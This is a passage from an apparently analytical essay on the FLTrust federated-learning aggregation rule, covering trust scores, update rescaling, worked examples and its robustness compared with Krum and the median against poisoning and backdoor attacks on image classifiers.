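| 0.25 | 256 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 640 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 6,400 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The middle rows describe ordinary training, since McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch typically grew at least tenfold during a run. The last row is also plausible for harder tasks, since Aach and colleagues measured noise scales of up to tens of thousands of images for ResNets on CIFAR-10. At a noise scale of 20,000 and Cao's batch size of 64 for that dataset, the expected cosine would be about 0.003. This figure gives only an order of magnitude, because Aach's networks were larger than Cao's and used a different optimiser.

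Companies that train large language models often deal with the growing noise by enlarging the batch during training. Llama 3's batches, for example, went from 4 million to 16 million tokens (*LIBRA*, 2026). Cao's team kept the server's batch the same size throughout, which helps explain why 500 root examples worked only slightly better than 100. A larger root dataset gives the server more variety over many rounds but does not make any single round's root update less noisy.

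Low scores alone do no harm. The server divides by the sum of the scores, so 100 clients that all score 0.05 have the same influence as 100 clients that all score 1. The harm depends on how the scores vary around their average. Suppose the noise lies mostly in 1,000 directions, so that chance alone moves a cosine by about 0.03. When the expected cosine is 0.05, about 7% of honest clients would fall below zero and have no influence in that round. At 0.005, about 44% would. The server would then be choosing among honest clients almost at random, favouring those whose batches happened to resemble its own. Malicious clients can avoid this problem by sending updates that closely follow the root direction, which can score many times higher than honest ones.

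### Unusual data and longer local training

The estimate leaves out two things that lower honest scores further: clients and server may draw their examples from different distributions, and each may take more than one step.

When data are non-IID, each client has its own true gradient, which agrees only in part with a balanced root update. *FoggyTrust* (2026) therefore warns that FLTrust's server may distrust honest clients simply because their data differ from the root dataset. It also says that FLTrust assumes roughly IID data. That claim is too strong as a description of how the rule behaves in practice, since FLTrust's error was only 0.05 on MNIST-0.5, where the data are clearly non-IID.

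This may not hold for more extreme data. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) tested a different defence, which judges each client against the others in the same round. The defence kept fewer honest clients as the mix of labels became more uneven across clients. The paper recommends putting doubtful clients on a kind of probation instead of applying one permanent threshold. FLTrust already does something similar for scores above zero, by giving doubtful updates less weight, but it has a hard threshold at zero.

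Longer local training also makes honest updates differ more in direction. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the cosine between honest clients' updates in a next-word prediction task built from posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each of 50 clients per round made one full pass over its own posts, and the resulting updates were on average almost perpendicular to one another. The length of the averaged update confirmed this, since it fell by about half with four times as many clients, as happens when averaging perpendicular vectors. When clients instead computed a single gradient over all their data, averaging over more clients shortened the result only slightly, which suggests that these gradients pointed in more similar directions.

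If a root update resembled another client's update, most trust scores in such a system would be close to zero. These scores could still be useful, because in a large model even a cosine of 0.02 can be well above chance. However, Cao's experiments used a single local step, so they do not show how well the score works after a full pass over the local data.

### Trust scores in a fine-tuning experiment

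In *Federated Art Chase*, written for a summer school on federated learning, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) recorded the trust scores of honest and malicious clients in every round. They used a setting common in industry, where a company first trains a model centrally and then adapts it on users' devices.

They started with a small image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on 40,000 sketches in ten classes, such as circle, star and donut. The model reached 97.5% accuracy. They then froze everything except the last layer and distributed the model to ten simulated clients, who trained that layer's 12,810 parameters, 1.3% of the total. Each client had between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, chosen because they were difficult for the model, with an uneven mix of classes. In each of the 50 training rounds, every client made one pass over its data.

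The server kept 1,000 of the sketches from the central stage, 100 per class, as its root dataset. In each round, it made one pass over them using the same optimiser as the clients. A company that fine-tunes a model itself already has clean examples, which removes much of the difficulty of collecting root data.

In the backdoor attack, each malicious client added a small white pattern to the corner of 20% of its training sketches and relabelled those sketches as donuts. It then trained normally and sent the result unaltered. The table compares FLTrust with FedAvg. Trust scores are averages over all rounds, and "weight" is the malicious clients' share of the global update.

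| Malicious clients | Honest trust score | Malicious trust score | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust | Attack success, FedAvg | Attack success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.386 | – | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.385 | 0.187 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.419 | 0.219 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.429 | 0.159 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
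| 10 of 10 | – | 0.250 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust cut the attack success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when there was no attack. With five malicious clients, FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not stop it, as the success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50.

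Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a narrow form of label flipping, in which malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. With three malicious clients, the model trained with FedAvg classified 12.6% of circles as donuts, compared with 0.8% for FLTrust. With five, the attack affected neither rule, because those clients held only 21% of all the circles. Their average trust score, 0.285, was the highest of any malicious group, because their updates came mostly from correctly labelled data. Across both attacks, average trust scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious clients and from 0.38 to 0.43 for honest ones.

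Large samples probably help explain why honest clients scored near 0.4 even though the model was already accurate when they began. Each client update used about 1,200 sketches on average and each root update used 1,000, compared with 32 images in Cao's digit experiments. At a noise scale of about 1,650, the estimate above gives a cosine of 0.4 for samples of this size and 0.02 for two batches of 32. The comparison is loose because the clients took several steps with an adaptive optimiser and had non-IID data.

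### A soft weight instead of a filter

All ten clients had a positive trust score in every round of every run, so FLTrust never excluded a client and the score acted only as a soft weight. Removing the cut-off ruined the model in Cao's experiment, but it would have made no difference here. With three malicious clients scoring 0.219 each and seven honest clients scoring 0.419 each, the two groups' scores added up to 0.66 and 2.93, which left the attacker with about 18% of the total.

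The backdoor's success rate fell much more than the attacker's weight did. Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that rescaling also helped, since it prevents malicious updates from entering at their full length, which may be right but is not established by their results. Under FedAvg, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 21.9% as the attacker's share of the weight rose from 9.8% to 34.3%. Halving the weight could therefore account for much of the drop by itself, and the study did not test FLTrust without rescaling.

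A poisoned update keeps a positive score because most of the data behind it are clean. If 20% of a client's sketches are poisoned, its update for a single gradient step is 0.8 times the average step for its clean sketches plus 0.2 times the average step for its poisoned ones. Suppose the average clean step has length 1 and a cosine of 0.4 with the root update. The root dataset contains no sketches with the trigger, so the root update has little component along the direction that links the trigger to the donut label, and we can treat the average poisoned step as perpendicular to both the root update and the average clean step. Suppose the average poisoned step has length 6, since examples the model gets badly wrong produce large gradients. The combined update then extends $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ along the root direction and has a total length of $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 1.2^2} = 1.44$, so its cosine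 with the root update is 0.22.

These numbers are invented, but they show how an update can carry a strong backdoor and lose only about half of its score. The score would fall to zero only if the poisoned sketches pushed the update against the root direction four times as hard as the clean ones pushed it along that direction. A backdoor attack doesn't require this, because it is designed to leave the model's behavior on ordinary sketches unchanged. The score more easily catches the attacks in Cao's experiment that flip every label or reverse the direction of training, because they work directly against what the model learns from the root examples.

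The score also applies to the whole update, so the server cannot keep the clean part and discard the poisoned part. Each malicious client therefore adds some of the backdoor in every round. Because the server divides by the sum of the scores, a low score protects the model only if other clients score higher. When all ten clients were malicious, their average score was only 0.25, but the division restored their full influence and the backdoor reached 50.2%.

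Several features of the study limit how far its results generalize. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once, so small differences may be due to chance. With ten clients, the result also depends on which ones the attacker controls, as the label-flipping runs showed. Because clients trained only the last layer, the attacker had to build the backdoor from features that the frozen network already computed, which is harder than training a whole network to detect the trigger. The root sketches came from the same distribution as the test sketches, which favours FLTrust. The attackers were also weak by the standards of this literature, because they neither enlarged their updates nor shaped them to agree with the root update.

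## Rescaling and averaging

The trust score depends only on the direction of a client update, so a client could still dominate the average by sending an enormous one. To prevent this, the server rescales every client update to the length of the root update:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

The direction stays the same. If the root update has length 2, a client update of length 5 shrinks to two fifths of its size and one of length 0.5 grows fourfold. The server then averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score:

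$$g = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} TS_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} TS_j}$$

The length of a client's update affects neither its score nor the rescaled update, so an attacker's only useful choice for each malicious client is the direction of its update.

### The complete round

1. The server sends the current global model $w$ to all clients or to a random sample of them.
2. Each of these clients takes $R$ training steps on its own data and returns its client update $g_i$.
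3. Meanwhile, the server takes $R$ steps from the same model on the root dataset and obtains the root update $g_0$.
4. For each client update, the server computes the cosine $c_i$ with the root update and sets $TS_i = \max(0, c_i)$.
5. It rescales each client update to the length of $g_0$.
6. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, to get the global update $g$.
7. It sets $w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the global learning rate, and starts the next round.

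Clients do the same work under FLTrust as under FedAvg, and the server does only a little more. In the sketch experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis found that a 50-round run took an average of 11.57 seconds with FedAvg and 12.31 seconds with FLTrust, an increase of 6.4%.

FLTrust does not weight clients by how many examples they hold. Under FedAvg, the server usually has to rely on the number each client reports, so a malicious client can gain weight by exaggerating it. FLTrust prevents this, but it also gives a client with 2,000 examples the same weight as one with 20 if their scores are equal. When clients train on all their data, the client with more examples will tend to send a less noisy update and earn a higher score, which restores some of the difference in weight. In the phone-sensor dataset that Cao and colleagues used, the clients held between 281 and 409 examples, so weighting by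 count would have changed little.

If every client scores zero, the formula divides zero by zero and the average is undefined. Perifanis and Pavlidis have the server apply the root update in that case, though the case never arose in their runs. Applying the root update is safe as long as the root dataset is clean, but the server trains only on its own data for that round. The server could also leave the model unchanged and wait for the next round.

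The all-zero case should be rare with many honest clients, but it could occur late in training if few take part. At the noisiest setting in the estimate above, each honest client had a 44% chance of falling below zero. If these chances were independent, all the scores would be zero about once in 60 rounds with five honest clients, and once in 3,700 with ten.

A sum of trust scores just above zero may be more dangerous than a sum of exactly zero. If only one client has a positive score, it receives all the weight, whether its score is 0.9 or 0.001. The server then moves the model in the direction of that client's update by the full length of the root update, even if the two updates are almost perpendicular.

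### One round by hand

Suppose the model has two parameters, the root update is $(2, 0)$, and three of the five clients are malicious.

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) | 33.6% |
| Honest | (4, −3) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) | 44.8% |
| Malicious | (−3, −4) | 5 | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0% |
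| Malicious | (−3, −4) | 5 | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 0% |
| Malicious | (5, −12) | 13 | 0.385 | 0.385 | (0.77, −1.85) | 21.6% |

The scores add up to 1.785. The two coordinates of the global update are

$$\frac{0.6 \cdot 1.2 + 0.8 \cdot 1.6 + 0.385 \cdot 0.77}{1.785} \approx 1.29, \qquad \frac{0.6 \cdot 1.6 - 0.8 \cdot 1.2 - 0.385 \cdot 1.85}{1.785} \approx -0.40$$

With the two honest clients alone, FLTrust would have given (1.43, 0). The cut-off removes two of the attackers. The third attacker keeps about a fifth of the weight because its update points partly in the same direction as the root update, and it lowers the second parameter by 0.40.

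The next table compares FLTrust with the other rules on the same five updates. Its third column gives the cosine between each global update and the average of the two honest updates, (3.5, 0.5). For the last column, the third attacker multiplies its update by 100 and sends (500, −1200).

| Rule | Global update | Cosine with honest average | Global update after the multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
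| FLTrust | (1.29, −0.40) | 0.90 | (1.29, −0.40) |
| FedAvg, equal weights | (1.2, −3.8) | 0.16 | (100.2, −241.4) |
| Median | (3, −4) | 0.48 | (3, −4) |
| Krum, $f = 1$ | (−3, −4) | −0.71 | (−3, −4) |

Multiplying the update changes only FedAvg's result, but the attackers had already corrupted the results of the median and Krum by outnumbering the honest clients. The median takes its first coordinate from an honest client and its second from a malicious one, which produces an update that no client sent.

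Krum chooses one of the two identical malicious updates. With $f = 1$, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, which gives 0 + 50 = 50 for each copy and 100 for the lower-scoring honest update. There are actually three attackers, but Krum cannot use $f = 3$ because each score would then cover $5 - 3 - 2 = 0$ neighbours. Even $f = 2$ is outside Krum's guarantee when there are only five clients.

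### Training without rescaling

Cao's team tested two versions of FLTrust that change only the rescaling. In FLTrust-NoNorm, the server leaves every update at its original length. In FLTrust-ParNorm, it shrinks updates longer than the root update but does not enlarge shorter ones. The table gives test errors on MNIST-0.5, where 20 of the 100 clients are malicious in each attack. For the Scaling attack, the second number is the attack success rate.

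| | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Shrinking only | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Full rule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.06 |

Without rescaling, the Scaling attack destroys the model. Each malicious client multiplies its update by 100, the number of clients, and the trust scores don't prevent this because they don't depend on an update's length. But the attack did not plant a working backdoor, and only 8% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label. Under FedAvg, the same attack worked as intended, with a success rate of 100% and an ordinary test error of 0.02. Cao and colleagues do not explain why the attack destroyed the model in one case but not the other.

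The other attacks barely affect the version without rescaling, but this is weak evidence that rescaling matters only against the Scaling attack. Cao's adaptive attack, as described, gives each malicious update the same length as the root update, because no other length would help under the full rule. An attacker who knew that the server did not rescale updates could enlarge the same malicious updates.

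### Whether enlarging short updates helps

Shrinking long updates is clearly necessary, but the case for enlarging short ones is weaker. The full rule has a lower error than shrinking alone in four of the six columns, by 0.01 each time, and the same error in the other two. Because Cao's team rounded the errors to two decimals, the true difference in those four columns could be anything from almost zero to almost two percentage points. The comparison also covers only one dataset.

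If the server shrank long updates but didn't enlarge short ones, attackers could always send theirs at the full root length, while honest clients with shorter updates would lose influence. Cao and colleagues give a different reason for enlarging short updates. They argue that these are more likely to come from honest clients, so enlarging them reduces the attackers' share of the result. This argument is weaker because an attacker can send an update of any length, so shortness is not itself a sign of honesty.

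How much they would lose depends on how much data each side uses. In the earlier noise estimate, the squared length of a one-step update was $G + V/n$. With $G = 1$ and $V = 64$, an update from 32 examples has length 1.73 and one from 600 examples has length 1.05. The 600-example update is more accurate, but under shrinking alone it would count about 40% less than the 32-example update with the same trust score. In Cao's experiments, clients and server used batches of the same size, so most updates were probably already close to the root length, which would explain why enlarging made so little difference.

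Enlarging short updates also magnifies noise. A client whose examples the model already handles well has little to correct, so it sends a short update that is mostly noise. The server also shrinks the long updates from clients whose examples the model gets wrong. Rescaling therefore discards information about which clients most need the model to change, which might be those with rare classes or unusual handwriting.

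Later methods still lengthen short updates as well as shrink long ones, without settling whether they should do both. *FL-OA* (2026), a framework for networks of smart devices, rescales every update to the length of the server's own update on the grounds that malicious devices may send excessively large updates. This justifies shrinking long updates but doesn't explain why short ones should be lengthened.

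Enlarging short updates seems worth keeping, mainly because it prevents attackers' updates from being longer than honest ones when the honest ones are short. The benefit measured on MNIST-0.5 is too small to settle whether to keep it.

### What the formula guarantees

Every rescaled update has the same length as the root update, $\lVert g_0 \rVert$, so their average, the global update, is never longer than that, however many clients are malicious. In the worked round, the global update has length 1.35 and the root update has length 2.

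The rule also guarantees some movement in the root direction. A rescaled update extends a distance $\lVert g_0 \rVert\, c_i$ along that direction. For every client the server accepts, $c_i$ equals the trust score, and rejected clients have no weight. As a fraction of the root update's length, the progress of the global update along the root direction is therefore

$$P = \frac{\langle g, g_0 \rangle}{\lVert g_0 \rVert^2} = \frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{k} \sum_i TS_i$$

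where $k$ is the number of accepted clients. The right-hand side is their mean score. Clients with higher scores also have more weight, so $P$ exceeds the mean unless all the scores are equal. The difference is the variance of the scores divided by their mean. In the worked round, $P = 1.148/1.785 = 0.643$, while the mean score of the three accepted clients is 0.595. Multiplying 0.643 by the root length of 2 gives the first coordinate again, 1.29.

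If the server accepts at least one client, $P$ is positive. With a single training step and a small enough learning rate, the global update then reduces the loss on the server's own batch.

Attackers can slow this progress only a little. Suppose 80 honest clients each have a score of 0.3, so that $P = 0.3$ without an attack. Adding 20 malicious clients lowers $P$ the most, to 0.28, if each of them scores about 0.14. Lower scores would give them too little weight to matter, while with higher scores their updates would start to add to the progress.

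The guarantee is much weaker for the part of the global update perpendicular to the root update. This part can point in any perpendicular direction, and only the limit on total length restricts its size, which can reach $\lVert g_0 \rVert \sqrt{1 - P^2}$. At $P = 0.3$, that is 95% of the root update's length, more than three times the progress along the root direction. The accepted updates can lie anywhere on a half-sphere around the root update. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) builds the half-sphere restriction into its version of FLTrust by having clients submit updates in a format that cannot represent a negative coordinate in the root direction.

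In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that FLTrust can let a malicious direction persist because it controls an update's length separately from its direction. Their method keeps the rescaling but also pulls each update towards the root update before averaging.

If the server removed the sideways part, it would move only along the root update, as if it were training on the root dataset alone, and the model would be much less accurate. Much of what the clients contribute is sideways even when nobody attacks. Suppose honest updates have a cosine of one third with the root update, only because of the noise in their batches. Averaging many honest updates cancels most of that noise, so the result is close to the true gradient. The true gradient's component along the root update is then about 58% of its length, and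 its perpendicular component is about 82%. (The two do not add up to 100% because they are the sides of a right-angled triangle.) Pulling updates towards the root update therefore reduces the honest clients' correction as well as the malicious push.

The risk grows as honest scores fall. If 80 honest clients score 0.05 each, their scores total only 4. Twenty attackers who know the root update could send identical updates that score 0.6 each. Their scores would total 12, giving them three quarters of the weight. They would push the model sideways by 0.6 of the root update's length, while the honest clients' shared sideways push would be only about 0.05 under the same noise assumptions. The attackers would speed up progress along the root direction, but they would also control almost all of the model's sideways movement.

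This calculation shows how much control the formula allows an attacker, but not how much damage the attacker could do with it. Cao's adaptive attack could use such directions, but with 20% of clients malicious it barely raised the error on MNIST-0.5. The attack may not have found the best directions, or pushing a digit classifier sideways may do little harm while every round also improves its fit to the root digits.

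### The root update sets the step size

Because the server rescales every client update to the length of the root update $g_0$, the root dataset determines how far the model moves as well as which clients have influence. Once the model fits the root examples closely, their gradient is small, and so is $g_0$. The server then shrinks all the client updates, even if the clients' data could still improve the model considerably.

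In the straight-line example, the line with slope 2 and intercept 1 passes through both root examples, so the root update is zero. Even if every client sent $(0.3,\ -0.2)$ because a steeper line fit its own data better, the server would rescale these updates to zero, and the model would not change.

A neural network could reach a similar state because the server uses the root examples so often. On MNIST-0.5, the server draws 32 of its 100 examples in each of 2,000 rounds, so it uses each one about 640 times. A client with 600 images uses each image about 107 times. Every global update has a component along the root direction, so the model gradually fits the root examples.

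FedAvg's steps also become shorter as training converges, but the clients' own data determine when. FLTrust's steps become too short when the model fits the particular root examples better than it fits the clients' data. Noise alone does not cause this, because random differences between the root examples keep the root update long as long as the model does no better on them than on new examples. In the noise estimate, when $G$ falls from 1 to 0.01 with batches of 32, the length of the root update falls only from 1.73 to 1.42.

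This effect follows from the formula, but there seems to be no direct measurement of it. The published results for FLTrust include errors and trust scores, but neither Cao's team nor Perifanis and Pavlidis report how the length of the root update changed during training. The closest support comes from *Federated Learning with Server Learning* (2022), which analyses a different method where the server trains on its own data to correct the model it gets from the clients. According to that analysis, the server's contribution becomes insignificant when its gradient is small, as happens when it overfits, and a small server dataset makes overfitting easy. In FLTrust, a small server gradient would limit the clients' contribution as well.

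Some indirect evidence suggests that the effect was mild in Cao's experiments. On MNIST-0.5, the training error fell as fast with FLTrust as with FedAvg. Without an attack, FLTrust's final error was the same as FedAvg's on two of the six datasets and 0.01 or 0.02 higher on the other four. Shorter steps could have caused part of this gap, but so could the cut-off, which excludes some honest clients, and the published results do not separate the two causes.

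Two features of the sketch experiment would hide the effect, although it might look like a better test because the model had already trained on most of the root sketches but not on the clients' harder ones. Clients and server trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps the size of each step roughly constant even when gradients are small, so the root update would not shrink much. Perifanis and Pavlidis also compared accuracy on a set of sketches, 97.66% of which the model had classified correctly before federated training began, so slower learning from the clients would hardly show.

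Xiao and colleagues' method rescales updates in the same way. Their convergence proof excludes the problem by assuming that the ratio of the root update's length to each honest update's length stays between two fixed positive numbers. The lower limit rules out a root update that shrinks towards zero while honest updates stay long, and the upper limit rules out enlarging a tiny honest update without bound.

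The server could compensate for short steps by raising the global learning rate $\alpha$, but this would enlarge the malicious part of the global update by the same factor. It could instead set the step size independently of the root dataset. In *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024), the server normalises every client's vector and then multiplies the result by a learning rate it chooses for each round. In FLTrust, this would let training continue after the model had fitted the root examples. But the server would also take full-length steps when the root gradient was close to zero and its direction mostly noise, which is when the trust scores are least reliable.

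## FLTrust compared with Krum and median

Krum, the median and FLTrust all limit the harm that malicious clients can do, but the server needs different information for each.

| | Krum | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server must know or hold | a bound $f$ on the number of malicious clients | nothing | a clean, representative root dataset |
| Malicious clients allowed | $n > 2f + 2$ | fewer than half | no limit in the formula |
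| What enters the global update | one client update | the middle value of each parameter | every client update with a positive trust score |
| Main cost to the server | distances between all pairs of updates | sorting $n$ values for each parameter | one extra training run |

A company can have people inspect the examples in its root dataset, but it has no comparable way to check $f$, because an attacker who registers fake clients decides how many there are.

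*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLTrust's requirement more strictly, as a dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. But the distributions don't have to match exactly. In Cao and colleagues' bias tests, FLTrust still worked when 40% of the root examples came from one class.

### When the server gets $f$ wrong

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when the server prepares for $\hat f$ malicious clients but there are actually $f$. They proved that a rule can be robust against $\hat f$ malicious clients and still have unlimited error against $\hat f + 1$. Their example is the trimmed mean. Suppose three honest clients send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, two malicious clients send −1,000 each, and the server discards only one value from each end. It then averages −1,000, 0.8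 and 1.0, which gives about −333. If the malicious clients sent more negative values, the average would fall further.

The theorem proves that such rules exist, not that every rule breaks as soon as there is one malicious client too many. But Krum can also fail without limit, as a small example of our own shows. There are 11 clients and the server sets $f = 1$, so each score covers eight neighbours. Seven honest clients send 1. Of the four malicious clients, one sends −19 and three send −99.

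| Update | Squared distances to the eight nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | six of 0, one of 400, one of 10,000 | 10,400 |
| −19 | seven of 400, one of 6,400 | 9,200 |
| −99 | two of 0, one of 6,400, five of 10,000 | 56,400 |

Krum selects −19, a malicious update. If the attackers moved a thousand times further away, every score would grow by the same factor, so Krum would still select a malicious update. With the correct value, $f = 4$, each score would cover only five neighbours, the honest clients would score zero, and Krum would select their update, 1.

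Setting $\hat f$ too high is safer but costs accuracy. Chen and colleagues measure the error as Bareilles's team do, by the squared distance from the honest average divided by the squared spread of the honest updates. For any rule built to withstand $\hat f$ malicious clients, the worst case of this ratio is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the minimum is 0.125 if the server sets $\hat f = 10$, 0.29 if it sets $\hat f = 20$, and 0.80 if it sets $\hat f = 40$.

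The median has no $\hat f$ to set, but it has this drawback to the fullest extent. With 100 clients, it equals a trimmed mean that discards 49 values from each end, so it always trims enough for the largest attack it can withstand. Even when every client is honest, its worst-case ratio is 49/51, or 0.96.

FLTrust does not require choosing $\hat f$, but it does need a representative root dataset. The bias tests showed that an unrepresentative one can do as much damage as a poorly chosen $\hat f$.

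### The guarantee for MultiKrum

When the server does know $f$, the older rules have a kind of guarantee that FLTrust lacks. MultiKrum, the version of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates, gained one only in 2026, when Bareilles and colleagues proved that its error ratio is finite whenever $n > 2f$. If the server averages the $n - f$ updates with the lowest scores, the ratio is at most

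$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}} + \frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$$

For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the paper's upper bounds are 4.4 for MultiKrum and 7.8 for plain Krum. Its lower bounds are 1.3 and 1.6, so either method could have the higher true value. Still, the proof limits the damage from every possible attack, including unknown ones, and doesn't require the server to have any data.

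By this measure, FLTrust is not robust at all. Suppose the root update has length 2 and every client is honest and sends almost exactly $(5, 0)$. FLTrust's global update can't be longer than 2, so it misses the honest average by at least 3. The spread of the honest updates can be as small as we like, so the ratio has no upper limit. This result reflects the choice of measure more than any danger, since a shorter step in the right direction does little harm. But it does mean FLTrust's safety depends on the quality of the root update, whereas MultiKrum's guarantee depends only on the clients' updates and a correct $f$.

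### The 2021 results

Cao and colleagues compared the rules on all six datasets. The table gives the test errors for two of them, with 20 of 100 clients malicious in each attack. For the Scaling attack, the second number is the attack success rate.

| Dataset and attack | Krum | Median | FLTrust | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST-0.5**, no attack | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Label flipping | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
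| Krum attack | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Trim attack | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Scaling attack | 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| **CIFAR-10**, no attack | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Label flipping | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Krum attack | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Trim attack | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
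| Scaling attack | 0.44 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.96 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Adaptive attack | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Across the six datasets, FLTrust had a lower test error than Krum in all 36 comparisons and a lower one than the median in 34, though sometimes by only 0.01. The median clearly beat FLTrust only under the Scaling attack on the tissue images of CH-MNIST, where the median had an error of 0.11 and let through 1% of the backdoor inputs, compared with 0.14 and 3% for FLTrust.

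Krum performs better than its reputation suggests unless an attack targets it specifically. On MNIST-0.5, its error is 0.09 or 0.10 in every case except the Krum attack. Under the Trim attack, it is far more accurate than either the median or FedAvg. The Scaling attack's success rate against Krum is at most 7% on every dataset.

Some of Krum's results are probably noisy. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 0.54 with no attack and 0.44 under the Scaling attack. Cao's team suspect that the attack's extra training examples can make a model more accurate, but those examples probably had little effect here, because Krum seems to have rejected nearly all of the malicious updates.

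### Why Krum loses accuracy

Krum loses the benefit of averaging because it selects a single client's update at each step. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg combines 100 updates computed from 64 images each, so each step uses 6,400 images. Krum's step uses only 64, so the noise in its update has a hundred times the variance.

Krum's use of a single client's update is enough to explain its loss of accuracy on MNIST. Its error without an attack is 0.10 both on MNIST-0.1, where the data are IID, and on MNIST-0.5, where they are not. In principle, non-IID data make Krum worse because a single client's update favours the classes that client holds. Krum also picks the client with the lowest score, which is the one most like its neighbours, so clients with unusual data may never be selected.

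*SWB-DM* (2026), which proposes another robust rule, provides some evidence for this. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, Krum reached 43.1% accuracy when a tenth of the clients took part in each round but only 34.1% when half of them did. *SWB-DM* attributes the drop to the larger number of discarded updates, but Krum uses one update per round in either case. More likely, Krum's choice is closer to random when there are few candidates, so over many rounds it uses updates from more of the clients.

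*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) found that the loss of accuracy can fall on particular participants. In its experiments, several hospitals trained a skin lesion classifier together. Without an attack, the lowest balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) at any hospital was 45.5% with FedAvg, 39.0% with the median and 18.2% with Krum. MultiKrum, which averages more updates, reached 38.1%. With two malicious hospitals, the study marks both Krum and MultiKrum as invalid, because $n > 2f + 2$ then requires at least seven participants.

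### Why the median fails under the Trim attack

In the Trim attack, if the honest clients would have raised a parameter, all 20 malicious clients send values below the lowest of the 80 honest ones. When the server sorts the 100 values, the malicious ones fill the first 20 places, so the median falls between the 30th and 31st honest values instead of the 40th and 41st. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the attack lowers the median by about 0.31 standard deviations.

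How much this matters depends on how noisy the honest updates are. In the earlier noise estimate, with batches of 32 and a noise scale of 64, the standard deviation of a parameter's change is about 1.4 times its typical average change, and the attack cancels about 44% of that average change. At a noise scale of 640, the standard deviation is 4.5 times the average change, and the attack shifts the median by 1.4 times that change, so a typical parameter moves the wrong way. By this estimate, the median fails when training becomes noisy, even if the malicious fraction stays at 20%. Non-IID data spread the honest updates further.

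The same calculation may also explain why using the median failed to keep a backdoor out of the CIFAR-10 model. Each malicious client multiplied its update by 100, which puts most of its values outside the honest range. How far outside they are doesn't affect the median, but they still shift it towards them in each parameter, and the attackers all shift it in the same direction.

The median also loses accuracy when the clients' data differ, even without an attack. Suppose a parameter helps to recognise only one class, so 10 of 100 clients send updates that raise it by 1 and the others leave it unchanged. The average update is 0.1, but the median is zero, so the parameter stays the same and the model misses a change that would help it recognise that class.

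Krum resists the Trim attack because it measures the distance between whole updates. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a value just below all 80 honest ones is about 2.4 standard deviations from their mean. That distance would not stand out in one parameter, but the malicious updates are that far out in every parameter. In units of the honest variance, averaged over parameters, a malicious update's Krum score is about 400 and an honest one's is about 156, even though the malicious update's 19 copies lower its score. FLTrust would reject these updates because they oppose the honest change in every parameter, which is likely to make their cosine with the root update negative.

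### Was the comparison fair?

The Krum attack defeated Krum even though Cao's team had given Krum the true number of malicious clients. However, FLTrust had 100 clean, representative examples that Krum and the median lacked. This extra data cannot explain all of FLTrust's advantage, since a server that trained only on those examples had an error of 0.21 on MNIST-0.5.

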